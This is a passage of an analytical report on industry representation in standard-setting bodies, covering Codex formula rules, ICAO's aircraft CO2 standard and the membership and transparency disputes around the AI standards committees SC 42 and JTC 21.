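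A country's position can depend on the forum. In the nutrition committee, Mexico's delegation, which included company staff, supported a ban on cross-promotion. Shortly before the committee's 2019 session, however, Mexico told the WTO's council on intellectual property that Codex should check the proposals against trademark rules, and that trademark rules should take precedence. Different officials may have spoken in each forum, but the published positions do not show who wrote them.

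Governments also defend formula exports in the WTO, where companies have no seats. Russ and colleagues counted 245 questions, requests and complaints about formula in WTO bodies between 1995 and 2019. Of these, 135 were about countries applying to join. Most of the others came from exporters such as the United States, the EU, Australia and New Zealand, and were about poorer countries.

Thailand received 21 of these interventions over 20 months when it proposed a law to restrict the marketing of formula. Nearly all were challenges to the proposal's scientific basis or claims that it departed from Codex standards. The final law allowed limited advertising of products for young children and cut the maximum prison sentence from three years to one. The timing suggests that the pressure had some effect, although domestic lobbying may also have contributed.

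This evidence points more strongly to the influence of government interests than to that of company advisers, but the two are hard to separate. Companies lobby ministries at home, and a trade ministry that has already adopted an industry position will argue for it even without company advisers in the delegation. A cleaner test would compare a country's comments before and after it removed its company advisers, with the same ministry in charge throughout. If the comments did not change, the advisers' presence probably mattered little.

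### The case for company advisers

In *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?*, Codex Alimentarius responds to critics by explaining that observers contribute expert views and technical knowledge, while members' delegations take the final decisions. Senior government authorities nominate those delegations. This describes the rules accurately and places responsibility on governments, which can refuse to bring company staff. But it is a better defence of industry observers than of industry advisers, because an adviser belongs to the delegation that takes the decision.

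The strongest argument for including company staff is that they know how food is made and tested. In the sweetness debate, one delegation pointed out that the stricter option would make soy-based products much less sweet than milk-based ones, which the committee did not intend. An observer noted that the rules also had to work for low-lactose products. A committee that misses such details could write a standard that manufacturers cannot follow or inspectors cannot enforce.

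Practical objections can make a rule clearer without weakening it. In its guidelines on foods for severely malnourished children, the nutrition committee deleted advice to use added sugar "sparingly" because it would be hard to enforce. It kept a limit of 20% of total energy, which an inspector can check, though one member wanted 15%. The report does not record whether company staff raised the enforcement problem.

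Advisers from outside government also help countries with few specialists. Civil society groups, like companies, join national delegations, and their members sat in those of Cambodia, Laos, Nepal and Tanzania. A rule that excluded everyone from outside government would remove these members too, and might hurt poor countries most.

Companies can provide much of this knowledge without joining a delegation, by sending data or speaking through associations that attend as observers. Russ and colleagues accept that industry data can improve standards but want clearer rules to separate supplying information from steering the process. A company employee who sits in the delegation may also learn the government's negotiating limits and can advise on which compromise to accept.

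Company experts can also be selective about the evidence they present. Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other formula makers funded an expert group's report on the composition of follow-up formula. Six countries cited the report's recommendations when arguing for a higher carbohydrate limit. A small ministry without its own nutrition scientists to check such a report may depend on the adviser who recommended it.

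People who defend the use of company advisers assume that officials weigh the advice and then decide. That is plausible for a delegation like the American one in 2017, which had 11 government members and six outsiders. The assumption fails when a company employee is the country's only delegate, because no official is in the room to weigh the advice.

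## How does selection work in aviation, where the committees are closed?

Codex publishes participant lists for its meetings, so researchers can count the company staff in each delegation. ICAO, a model for some proposals on overseeing AI, publishes much less. Its environmental committee meets in private, and outsiders have to look up each delegate's employer individually.

### Nominations to the technical bodies

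States nominate the 19 independent experts who serve three-year terms on the Air Navigation Commission, which reviews most of ICAO's draft standards. ICAO's list of the members in office on 1 October 2026 shows that 17 states, including the United States, China, Brazil and Uganda, each nominated one. Eight European countries, among them Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, jointly nominated another, and seven Nordic and Baltic countries nominated the last. Only 32 of ICAO's 193 member states took a direct part in nominating the current commission.

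Cost probably explains some of this. The commission usually holds three sessions a year of nine weeks each, including a three-week recess, and states pay their own nominees' expenses. A ministry that nominates a specialist may have to manage without them for up to half the year. Paying the expenses also gives the state some hold over a formally independent member, because it can nominate someone else when the three-year term ends.

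Environmental standards bypass the commission and its drafting panels. They go through a committee that reports directly to the Council.

### The environmental committee

The Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP) drafts ICAO's standards on aircraft noise and emissions. The Council set it up in 1983 to replace two older committees. *Overview of the Thirteenth Cycle of the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection*, by Lunter and Dickson, lists 33 member states and 22 observers. Lunter, from the Netherlands, chaired the committee from 2022 to 2025, and Dickson is its secretary. The observers, ten states and 12 organisations, take part in the work but not in the final decision.

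Members and observers nominate more than 1,200 experts to CAEP's working groups, which numbered 11 in the 2022–2025 cycle. An industry association with observer status can therefore place its own staff in a working group without asking any government. Lunter and Dickson write that the experts come from government agencies, industry, research groups and civil society, which gives CAEP a wide range of perspectives. ICAO doesn't publish the working groups' membership, so outsiders can't check the balance of interests.

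The full committee meets once every three years to agree its recommendations, and its discussions stay private until the Council approves the results and decides what to publish. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, which for observers carry "unlimited financial liability", according to *Revealed*, e-mc2.gr's repost of a February 2025 Guardian article. Journalists cannot attend, and ICAO does not release the papers that states and industry submit. In 2016 it turned away a European Parliament delegation on the grounds that CAEP was a technical meeting and not a political one, according to *ICAO decides CO2 standard* by Transport & Environment, a European campaign group.

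Some members want more openness. The US delegation said publicly in 2022 that it would make CAEP more accountable, and pointed out that other UN bodies release papers before their decision meetings. At the 2025 meeting, members proposed an ad hoc group to discuss governance.

### Counting company staff without their employers' names

The main counts come from InfluenceMap, a British think tank that studies how companies lobby on climate policy. It is not neutral, because it judges policies against climate benchmarks and its transport manager has called for a "hard course correction" at ICAO, although it says it takes no position on government policy. Its counts are more trustworthy than its conclusions because anyone with the attendance list could repeat the counts.

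CAEP's meeting reports list the delegates' names but not their companies. InfluenceMap searched for the names online, mainly on LinkedIn, and recorded who worked for aviation or fossil fuel companies. The table combines its results for the last two meetings, as reported in e-mc2.gr's repost of a Guardian article and in the Irish Examiner's *Industry has executed a ‘corporate capture’ of UN aviation body*.

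| | February 2022 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates in total | 439 | about 232, calculated from the published percentages |
| Delegates from industry associations | about 109 | 72 |
| State delegates who worked for companies | at least 16 | 8 |
| Industry share, counting both groups | 29% | 34% |
| Delegates from green groups | 11 | 5 |
| Industry association delegates per green delegate | 10 | 14 |
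| Delegates from the manufacturers' association | 62 | 41 |

The press has reported three figures for company employees in national delegations: eight at the 2025 meeting, at least 16 at the 2022 meeting, and "over 20" at ICAO climate meetings since 2016. The last figure comes from an October 2022 InfluenceMap report, described in Eco-Business' *Global sustainable jet travel talks too opaque, exposed to corporate tinkering*. Because it covers several meetings, the three figures cannot be used together to show a trend.

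InfluenceMap's *Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude* (2025) puts the ratio of industry to green delegates at 7:1 in 2019, 10:1 in 2022 and 14:1 in 2025. The latest rise came from a fall in green delegates, whose number dropped by more than half, while industry also sent fewer people than in 2022. Two more green delegates would have brought the ratio back to about 10:1. Industry's share of all delegates did grow, though even this depends on the total. Lunter and Dickson report more than 286 participants in 2025, which would make the 72 association delegates 25% of the meeting, not 31%.

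Whichever total is right, the manufacturers' association, the International Coordinating Council of Aerospace Industries Associations (ICCAIA), had more delegates than any state in 2025. Boeing and Airbus are the best-known companies it represents. Environmental groups can take part only through the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation (ICSA), while seven industry groups had access in 2022, according to InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2022).

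Researchers who look up delegates on LinkedIn miss people without profiles and can mistake a delegate's current job for the one they held at the meeting. For example, one US aviation official was in the American delegation in 2022 and later became a vice-president of Airlines for America, a trade association. The meeting's report listed him as a vice-chair for the next cycle. Lunter and Dickson, however, name two other people as the vice-chairs for that cycle.

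State-owned companies complicate the count further. The company staff in the 2022 delegations included people from Saudi Aramco, the Emirati oil company Adnoc, and the airlines Etihad and Emirates. Governments own or control all four and may regard their employees as public servants. Japan Airlines, which also had someone in a delegation, is a private company.

### ICAO's reply

ICAO has answered the criticism twice. In 2022, a spokesperson said that only countries make decisions, while industry and other observers provide technical expertise. Eco-Business reports in *UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks* that ICAO is not told whether national representatives also work for companies. The spokesperson called non-disclosure agreements "not unusual" in standard-setting because experts need to discuss privileged technical information freely.

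In 2025 ICAO said it was committed to more transparency and that the Council and Assembly review CAEP's results in open, broadcast sessions. These reviews are a safeguard, but they come after the committee has settled most of the detail. ICAO published the report of the February 2025 meeting seven months later, 11 days before the Assembly.

Protecting commercial secrets is a reasonable argument for withholding engine data, but it doesn't explain why ICAO also withholds delegates' employers and the limits each state argued for. One delegate told the Guardian that specific technical information might be sensitive but that secrecy should not be a general rule.

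The point about employers matters more for the choice of delegates, because if ICAO does not know who employs a national representative, it cannot apply any rule on conflicts of interest, and only the state can check for them. New Zealand asks its Codex advisers to disclose their interests before it accepts them. Nothing in ICAO's replies suggests that it requires states to do the same.

### The 2016 standard on aircraft CO2

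InfluenceMap concludes that industry has captured ICAO, meaning the agency serves the interests it should regulate. CAEP's best-documented decision, the first CO2 standard for aircraft, is a good test of this claim. The committee agreed the standard in February 2016 after six years of talks, and the Council adopted it in March 2017. As with other ICAO standards, states must apply it or notify ICAO of a difference.

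The standard limits an aircraft's metric value, which measures how much fuel it burns in cruise:

metric value = (average of 1/SAR) ÷ RGF^0.24

SAR, or specific air range, is the distance an aircraft flies on a given amount of fuel. RGF is a measure of cabin floor area. A lower score is better, and heavier aircraft have a higher limit. Doubling the floor area lowers the score by only about 15%. ICSA objected that the formula ignores an aircraft's empty weight. Two aircraft with the same maximum take-off mass, floor area and SAR get the same score, although the one with the lower empty weight can carry more passengers or freight.

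CAEP considered ten levels of strictness, with ten the toughest. It set separate limits for new types (designs that apply for certification from 2020) and for models already in production. The parties' opening positions became public because the European Parliament posted a briefing for its rejected delegation. Transport & Environment, a member of ICSA, summarised the positions on aircraft over 60 tonnes. The last row gives the result reported in Agence Europe's *Aviation edges towards agreement on limiting CO2 emissions* (2016).

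| | New types | Models in production |
|---|---|---|
| Green groups (ICSA) | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 9 | 8–9 |
| European Union | 7 or more | 6 or more |
| Manufacturers (ICCAIA) | 6 | 2 |
| Agreed | 8.5 | 7, binding on all by 2028 |

The manufacturers' association got neither of the levels it asked for. Its proposal for models in production matched technology that first flew in the early 1980s. The agreed levels fall between the American and European positions, which suggests that bargaining between states mattered more than the association's proposals. But opening positions are partly tactical, and both Boeing and Airbus welcomed the result.

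The hardest argument was about models in production. European representatives refused to go above level 6, while the United States and Canada would not go below 7 and at one stage did not rule out breaking off the talks, according to Airwise's *ICAO Seeks Agreement On Aircraft Emission Rules* (2016). The Americans got level 7, but the Europeans led a successful effort to exempt older models until 2028, five years later than the United States wanted. Sources with direct knowledge of the talks gave that account in Eco-Business' *Airline manufacturers escape threat of big costs from new UN climate standards*, a Reuters report. A European diplomat conceded that the negotiation "was not completely detached from commercial considerations".

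### What was technically possible

In 2013 CAEP decided to consider only technology that would be flight-qualified in 2016. Industry promoted this rule and civil society groups opposed it, according to Transport & Environment's *Aviation emissions and ICAO’s CO2 standard for new aircraft* (2016). The first new type under the standard would not fly before about 2024, so the committee had excluded about eight years of progress before it discussed any limits. Manufacturers also declined to estimate the performance of aircraft that might first fly after about 2025.

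ICSA's *ICAO's CO2 Standard for New Aircraft*, a paper for ICAO's 2016 Assembly, argued that every new type would pass anyway, because airlines don't buy new aircraft that burn more fuel than the old ones. The Airbus A320neo and Boeing 737 MAX already beat level 7 by at least one level, more than a decade before it would bind them. ICSA added that ICAO's independent experts had found in 2010 that strong regulation could cut new aircraft's fuel burn per tonne-kilometre by up to 1.74% a year, while ICSA put the normal rate of improvement at around 1%. It accepted that the rule for modified designs would prevent backsliding.

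ICSA has an interest in a stricter limit, but later research points the same way. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, found that the average new passenger jet already complied, so it did not expect the standard to make manufacturers improve their aircraft further (*U.S. Passenger Jets under ICAO's CO2 Standard, 2018-2038*). By 2024 the average new aircraft beat the 2028 limit by 8%, according to an ICCT study reported by GreenAir News. ICCT estimated that the standard lagged the best technology by about a decade.

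The US government claimed much larger reductions, of up to 650 million tonnes of CO2 between 2020 and 2040. Transport & Environment replied in *A flying fairy tale* that this figure assumed manufacturers would upgrade older models voluntarily, well before the 2028 deadline. Even 650 million tonnes would be about 2% of the 31 billion tonnes that the group expected aviation to emit in that period.

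Negotiators had reasons to be cautious. A new engine can cost billions of dollars to design and certify, and a limit that an aircraft cannot meet ends its production. These costs justify giving manufacturers time to adapt, and perhaps a weaker limit for old models, but they do less to justify basing the limit for new designs on 2016 technology.

### The tightening agreed in 2025

In February 2025 CAEP recommended stricter CO2 and noise limits together for the first time. The Council adopted them on 27 March 2026. From the end of 2031, the CO2 limit becomes 10% tighter for large new aircraft types and 3% tighter for small ones. Models in production face a new limit from 2035.

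ICAO's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) describes how the working groups prepared the choice, in far more detail than the public got in 2016. The groups again defined feasible technology as flight-qualified by a fixed year, this time 2029. Manufacturers then told them how far each aircraft could improve under each option, and also supplied the CO2 values for 115 of the 137 aircraft entries that needed them. Two values came from a public European database and 20 from independent modelling software, which the groups used only after the manufacturers approved it.

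For large new aircraft types, the groups studied seven options, from 3% to 17% tighter than the 2016 limit. They included the 17% option only to test the edge of the analysis, so the agreed 10% is towards the stricter end of the other six. ICCT had called for a standard 15% tighter.

The rule for models in production is closer to the weak end of the options considered. For large aircraft, those options ranged from the 2016 limit for new types to 7% below it. ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards* gives the resulting limits. Aircraft between 70 and 115 tonnes, a range that includes most of the A320 and 737 families, must meet the 2016 new-type limit. Those above 150 tonnes must be 2% below it. Under 46 tonnes, the 2016 limit for models in production is unchanged.

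This second rule may well matter more. Since 2020, authorities have certified fewer than one new type a year. When ICCT published its study, manufacturers had committed to only one new type before 2035, Boeing's 777X. The stricter limit could therefore apply to very few aircraft for several years.

The assessment is also evidence that CAEP's decisions are partly political. A quieter aircraft can burn more fuel, so the committee had to weigh noise against CO2 emissions. The working groups refused to merge the two into one score because doing so would require "a policy value judgement which may differ across regions and/or States". They left that judgement to the committee's members, which strengthens the case for publishing who employs the members' delegates.

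### Would other delegates have chosen differently?

States may protect their manufacturers, whoever represents them. *Increased pressure on aviation’s market based measures*, by another campaign group, Carbon Market Watch, gave this explanation in 2016, and much of the evidence fits it. Europe's ceiling of level 6 was roughly the strictest level the Airbus A380 could meet. Canada pushed for strict limits, and the Canadian company Bombardier had a new jet that could easily meet level 7.

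Other states' behaviour fits less well. The United States backed limits that could have ended production of Boeing's 747-8 and forced the company to upgrade a freighter. This may be because American law let the US environmental regulator write its own standard if ICAO's was too weak. Transport & Environment suspected that the United States also wanted the delay to 2028, to protect the Boeing 767 freighter and tanker, but admitted this was speculation. Russia and Ukraine did not support the final deal, according to a European source quoted by Agence Europe, although ICSA listed a Russian airliner among those that could meet level 7 in time.

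A government's interests can therefore include its climate policy and domestic law as well as its aircraft industry. These would shape a career official's instructions as much as a company employee's. European states also have a joint working group on aviation and the environment, whose members attended the first meeting of CAEP's new cycle in December 2025, according to the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2025). A national delegate may arrive with a position that several countries have already agreed.

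The company staff known to be in national delegations also do not explain the CO2 standard well. The employers the Guardian named were oil companies and airlines, none of which builds aircraft. Airlines generally gain from lower fuel consumption, though their association, IATA, opposed the standard altogether in 2016.

InfluenceMap's argument for capture also relies on similarities between industry's requests and ICAO's decisions. In 2020 IATA sought a weaker baseline for ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme, under which airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere. ICAO supported the change a few months later in similar language, according to InfluenceMap's *Climate Negotiations at UN’s Aviation Agency at Risk of ‘Capture’ by Industry* (2022). Lobbying could explain this, but so could the pandemic, which gave governments their own reasons to limit their airlines' costs.

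Selection probably matters more in the working groups than in national delegations. The 2013 rule on technology narrowed the options long before ministers and journalists paid attention, and manufacturers supplied most of the data in both rounds. A state with no aircraft industry may have no engineer who can challenge that data and will depend on the experts that others nominate. Sending one independent engineer to a working group could do more for such a state than replacing its delegate at the final meeting.

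A researcher could test the effect of company delegates by comparing states that have no aircraft industry. If those with company staff in their delegations favoured weaker limits than the others, the choice of delegate would be a more likely cause. The researcher would need to know each delegate's employer and each state's position. ICAO's report on the 2025 meeting gives neither, and ICAO says it is not told who employs the delegates.

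## Who writes AI standards now?

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, writes standards for use worldwide, while JTC 21 writes the European standards for the EU's AI Act. Like ICAO's environmental committee, neither publishes a list showing who employs its members. There is more evidence about JTC 21 because a campaign group counted its members and then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

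### The leadership of SC 42

SC 42's 49 P-members have one vote each, but a few people hold the posts that steer the work between votes. ANSI, the American national body, provides the secretariat. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, the chair in January 2025 was a vice-president of the research arm of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Many working groups had convenors from companies, including Huawei, Fujitsu of Japan and the American chipmaker Nvidia, and another convenor was a consultant who had worked for Microsoft for 17 years. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had reason to stress these links, but it drew them from public information.

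The chair and the convenors judge whether there is consensus but must put national positions aside, so a Huawei chair doesn't give China an extra vote. Huawei employees don't necessarily represent China either, since the company also has staff on the French and British mirror committees, where they help decide France's and Britain's positions.

Figures on the rest of the membership are old. A 2004 study of ISO committees, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, found that industry and consultants together made up half the participants, academics less than a tenth and NGOs 3%. People who had worked in both AI committees told the group that JTC 21 was more diverse than SC 42, which they said consisted almost entirely of large technology companies. Their description of SC 42 is probably exaggerated, since India's planned 2024 delegation included academics and had more people from Tata Consultancy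 Services than from any American or Chinese company.

Membership is also a poor measure of how much a developing country contributes, since many of India's registered experts did not reply when their national body asked whether they were still active.

European trade unions and consumer groups are also weaker in SC 42. EU law gives them a place in European standardisation, but they have no automatic right to join the international committee. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part in both committees would double the resources they need.

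### Do the standards cover the most capable models?

By December 2025, SC 42's members had approved amendments adding generative AI to two of its basic standards, one on terminology and one on machine-learning systems, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). A JTC 21 task group reviews the newsletter.

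The other drafts then going through SC 42 were more general. One gave guidance on human oversight, another described what AI systems should log, and a third covered statistical methods for testing the robustness of neural networks. A developer of a very capable model could use all three, but none of them sets out how to test whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack or hide its behaviour from its overseers. SC 42's 2025 plan listed one potential topic on AGI, at least five years away.

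JTC 21's main task is also narrower than the AI Act. The Commission asked it for standards on high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as education, employment and the courts. The subjects include risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

For general-purpose models, which include the most capable ones, the EU turned first to a Code of Practice. Its AI Office invited model developers and national authorities to take part. The chairs included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, developers had workshops with the chairs that other groups did not attend. The AI Office decides who takes part, and national standards bodies appointed nobody, so their choice of delegates has had little to do with the EU's first rules for the most capable models.

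### Who takes part in JTC 21

ETUC reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, and that Japan and Canada sent observers. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, so about a third of those countries had nobody registered.

Four organisations take part under an EU regulation that gives certain interests a place in standardisation. They represent workers (ETUC), consumers (ANEC), environmental groups (ECOS) and small and medium-sized companies (Small Business Standards, or SBS). They have no vote, but some hold useful posts. SBS provides the convenor of the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness, which it and SBS proposed, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work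 from a distance, according to the European Commission.

Other non-profit organisations participate through national bodies. SaferAI, for example, attended the Copenhagen meeting as part of national delegations. Counting only observers would therefore miss some civil society participants, as well as company staff in delegations.

### What JTC 21 keeps confidential

CEN and CENELEC do not allow sharing working documents outside the participating bodies. They share the minutes and member list on an internal platform, but the list shows only which national body appointed each expert. A Microsoft employee appointed by the Irish body is therefore listed as an Irish expert.

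Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is implemented. A few have access to the platform. But in August 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. ICAO says much the same about national delegates who also work for companies.

A code of conduct adds to the secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as committing participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The European Commission gives a fuller wording that is less strict, in which the rule applies when somebody uses information that is not in the official minutes, and the other person can consent to being identified. It resembles the rule many conferences use, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

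Some participants read the code more broadly. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad that they prohibited even discussing who was on the committee. The expert had also waited nine months for access to documents.

Many other participants are open about their own role, and the committee has a public website and a LinkedIn group. The former chair Sebastian Hallensleben published a dashboard of the committee's projects in autumn 2024, a step he called highly unusual. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these efforts about what the committee is discussing, but little about the participants.

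### Corporate Europe Observatory's count

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list to work from, so it searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It added people whom others described as members and a few it found through conference pages. The search produced 143 names.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
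| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. Subtracting the other groups leaves 29 people, whom Corporate Europe Observatory does not describe. They may include civil servants and staff of standards bodies.

More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had only one representative. American companies employed nearly a quarter. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. Huawei also had four. Together, these five companies employed about 15 of the 143 people, or one in ten. That is a large share for five companies, but it doesn't show that they dominate the committee. Evidence of that has to come from the group's interviews about what happens in meetings.

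The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it had not confirmed every person's membership. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and everyone on the list was a member, the list was missing 57 people, and the share from corporations and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39% (if none of the 57 came from either) to 68% (if all did).

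The 55% figure is too high if consultants were more likely than civil servants to mention their role online. That is possible, because consultants gain clients by advertising their expertise, while civil servants have less to gain. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some members were more likely than others to mention their role.

### Why the Commission's two statements differ

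When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about its count, the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority and attributed this to the technical nature of standards (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). The Commission also said that people from civil society were clearly more numerous than in work on other safety laws, but it had no official figures at that stage.

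In February 2026, however, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group had launched on 14 March 2025. The Commission did not give the number of replies or the share of each group, and the full results are on the internal platform.

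The committee's membership may have changed between the two statements, but the same members could also have produced both, depending on who replied and how the survey classified them.

The Commission applies the questionnaire's result to all the experts in JTC 21, which is safe only if most of them replied or if those who didn't were similar to those who did. Answering was voluntary, and an expert who joined to defend fundamental rights has a strong reason to fill in a form about inclusiveness, while a company engineer who attends one working group may not bother.

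The treatment of consultants could matter even more. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as corporate because companies often pay them, but a self-employed consultant filling in a form might well choose "independent".

Reclassifying a few people in the group's own sample could reverse the majority. Academics, think tanks, civil society and the 29 unclassified people make up 65 of the 143, or 45%. If all 29 were officials or independents, and seven of the 24 consultants also called themselves independent, the total would rise to 72, or just over half. If all 24 consultants did so, it would be 62%. These totals depend on the assumption about the 29. Without them, academics, think tanks, civil society and all the consultants make up only 42% of the sample.

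SBS is also hard to classify. Its experts speak for businesses, so they could count as industry, but the EU groups SBS with the consumer and trade union organisations as needing support.

Both figures also count an expert who writes clauses every week the same as one who only reads the emails. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. If those writers all came from companies, civil society's share of the full list would be a poor guide to who chose the wording.

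According to ETUC, the questionnaire asked participants how much time they spent on the work, so the task group could compare the hours given by each interest. Publishing that comparison, along with the response rate and how the task group classified consultants, would do more to settle the dispute than another count of participants.

### How one company can sit in several delegations

A company can have people in several national delegations without permission from JTC 21. It can join the national body in each country where it has a branch, usually for a fee, and ask for an employee to sit on the mirror committee, which can then put that employee forward as an expert or a delegate. Where it has no office, it can pay a consultant who is already a member or is willing to join. Interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies do this, although the group did not name any consultants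 or clients.

At a JTC 21 meeting, participants learn a speaker's name and country. One expert described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Dornier also saw two employees of the same company, appointed by different countries, defend each other's comments. The membership list would not help a convenor spot this.

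A few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, so this evidence is easier to check than the LinkedIn search. In January 2025, companies made up more than half of the French committee, which included several participants from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM. Academics and researchers made up 18% and civil society 4%. Britain's committee had 89 members, more than half of them from industry and only two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and the committee included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

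These committees decide the national vote, so their membership matters even if the Commission is right about the experts in JTC 21. Civil society could be well represented in the European working groups and still have little say in how France or Britain votes on the finished text.

A company with seats on seven national mirror committees still has to persuade the other members of each committee to win that country's vote, and it may be one voice among dozens. Its influence grows when other members are inactive. If only about twenty members of an 89-member committee follow the work, a company with one seat is one of about twenty active voices. The company gains more influence in working groups, where participants can speak without first winning a national majority.

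Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Heads of delegation must present the position their mirror committee agreed, so they can't simply follow their employer's instructions, but they have some freedom in how they present it. One expert said a delegate can abstain in a way that leads others to object, or support a proposal half-heartedly.

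Ireland's national body and Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the meeting in Turin that November. When asked whether the Dublin venue was a conflict of interest, the European Commission replied that the host country's national body chooses the venue, and that the next plenary took place at a university in Bath. Hosting gives a company visibility and some goodwill, but nobody has linked either meeting to a change in a draft.

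### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts, make consultants declare their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on policy and must disclose their members and conflicts of interest.

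European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

The letter drew on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In the *James Elliott Construction* case of 2016, the court said that the Commission must monitor the work on harmonised standards in detail. In the *Public.Resource.Org* case of 2024, it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Anjinho found these judgments hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement to Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how CEN and CENELEC produced them.

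In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. It asks for the standards, follows the meetings and decides whether to cite the result in the Official Journal, which gives a standard its legal effect. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the AI Office planned to assess the final texts itself. Member states and the European Parliament can object if a cited standard proves inadequate. The Commission still maintained that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for the technical content.

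The Commission rejected the rules for expert groups for JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. The Commission argued that JTC 21 needs these companies' expertise and that they are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason not to exclude them, but it does less to justify hiding who they are, because a committee can publish its members' employers without barring anyone.

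The Commission's case against releasing documents was stronger. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that the 2024 judgment therefore does not cover drafts or minutes. Releasing them early could harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. The Commission added that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

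But the enquiry comes after the working group has settled most of the text. Readers of the draft can see what the experts chose, but not who argued for it or which alternatives they rejected. The argument about sales also applies better to drafts than to membership lists, since people don't buy a standard to find out who wrote it. In January 2025 the Commission had also cited the protection of personal data as a reason for withholding the list. Yet some national bodies publish their AI committees' membership, evidently within the law.

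In a letter dated 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho welcomed the detailed reply but wrote that important issues remained. The court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from CEN and CENELEC.

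The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo a meaningful review before the Commission approves them. She also noted the Commission's work to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested how. Two days later, she made this request the headline of a news item, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

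The Ombudsman judged the Commission's supervision, not the balance of the JTC 21 committee, because she oversees EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which does not control the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC. The case did make useful evidence public, most importantly that the Commission cannot tell from the platform who employs the experts.

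### Have the experts' affiliations changed the drafts?

Most of the evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standardisation, several of whom spoke anonymously. Many of those it named worked for trade unions, consumer groups or civil liberties organisations, though it also quoted Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time. The interviewees describe how influence works inside the meetings, but outsiders cannot check these accounts against the drafts.

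The most specific example is the word "risk". ISO and IEC standards treat it as risk to an organisation, which can be weighed against opportunity and profit, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both committees said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the ISO definition until JTC 21 examined it in light of the Act. The Commission shared the objection, which was one reason it found ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management.

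By these accounts, JTC 21 had a wider range of members than SC 42, which might have led it to notice different problems. It also had a law to apply and Commission officials in its meetings to explain that law. The same experts might have kept the ISO definition if they had been writing a purely voluntary standard.

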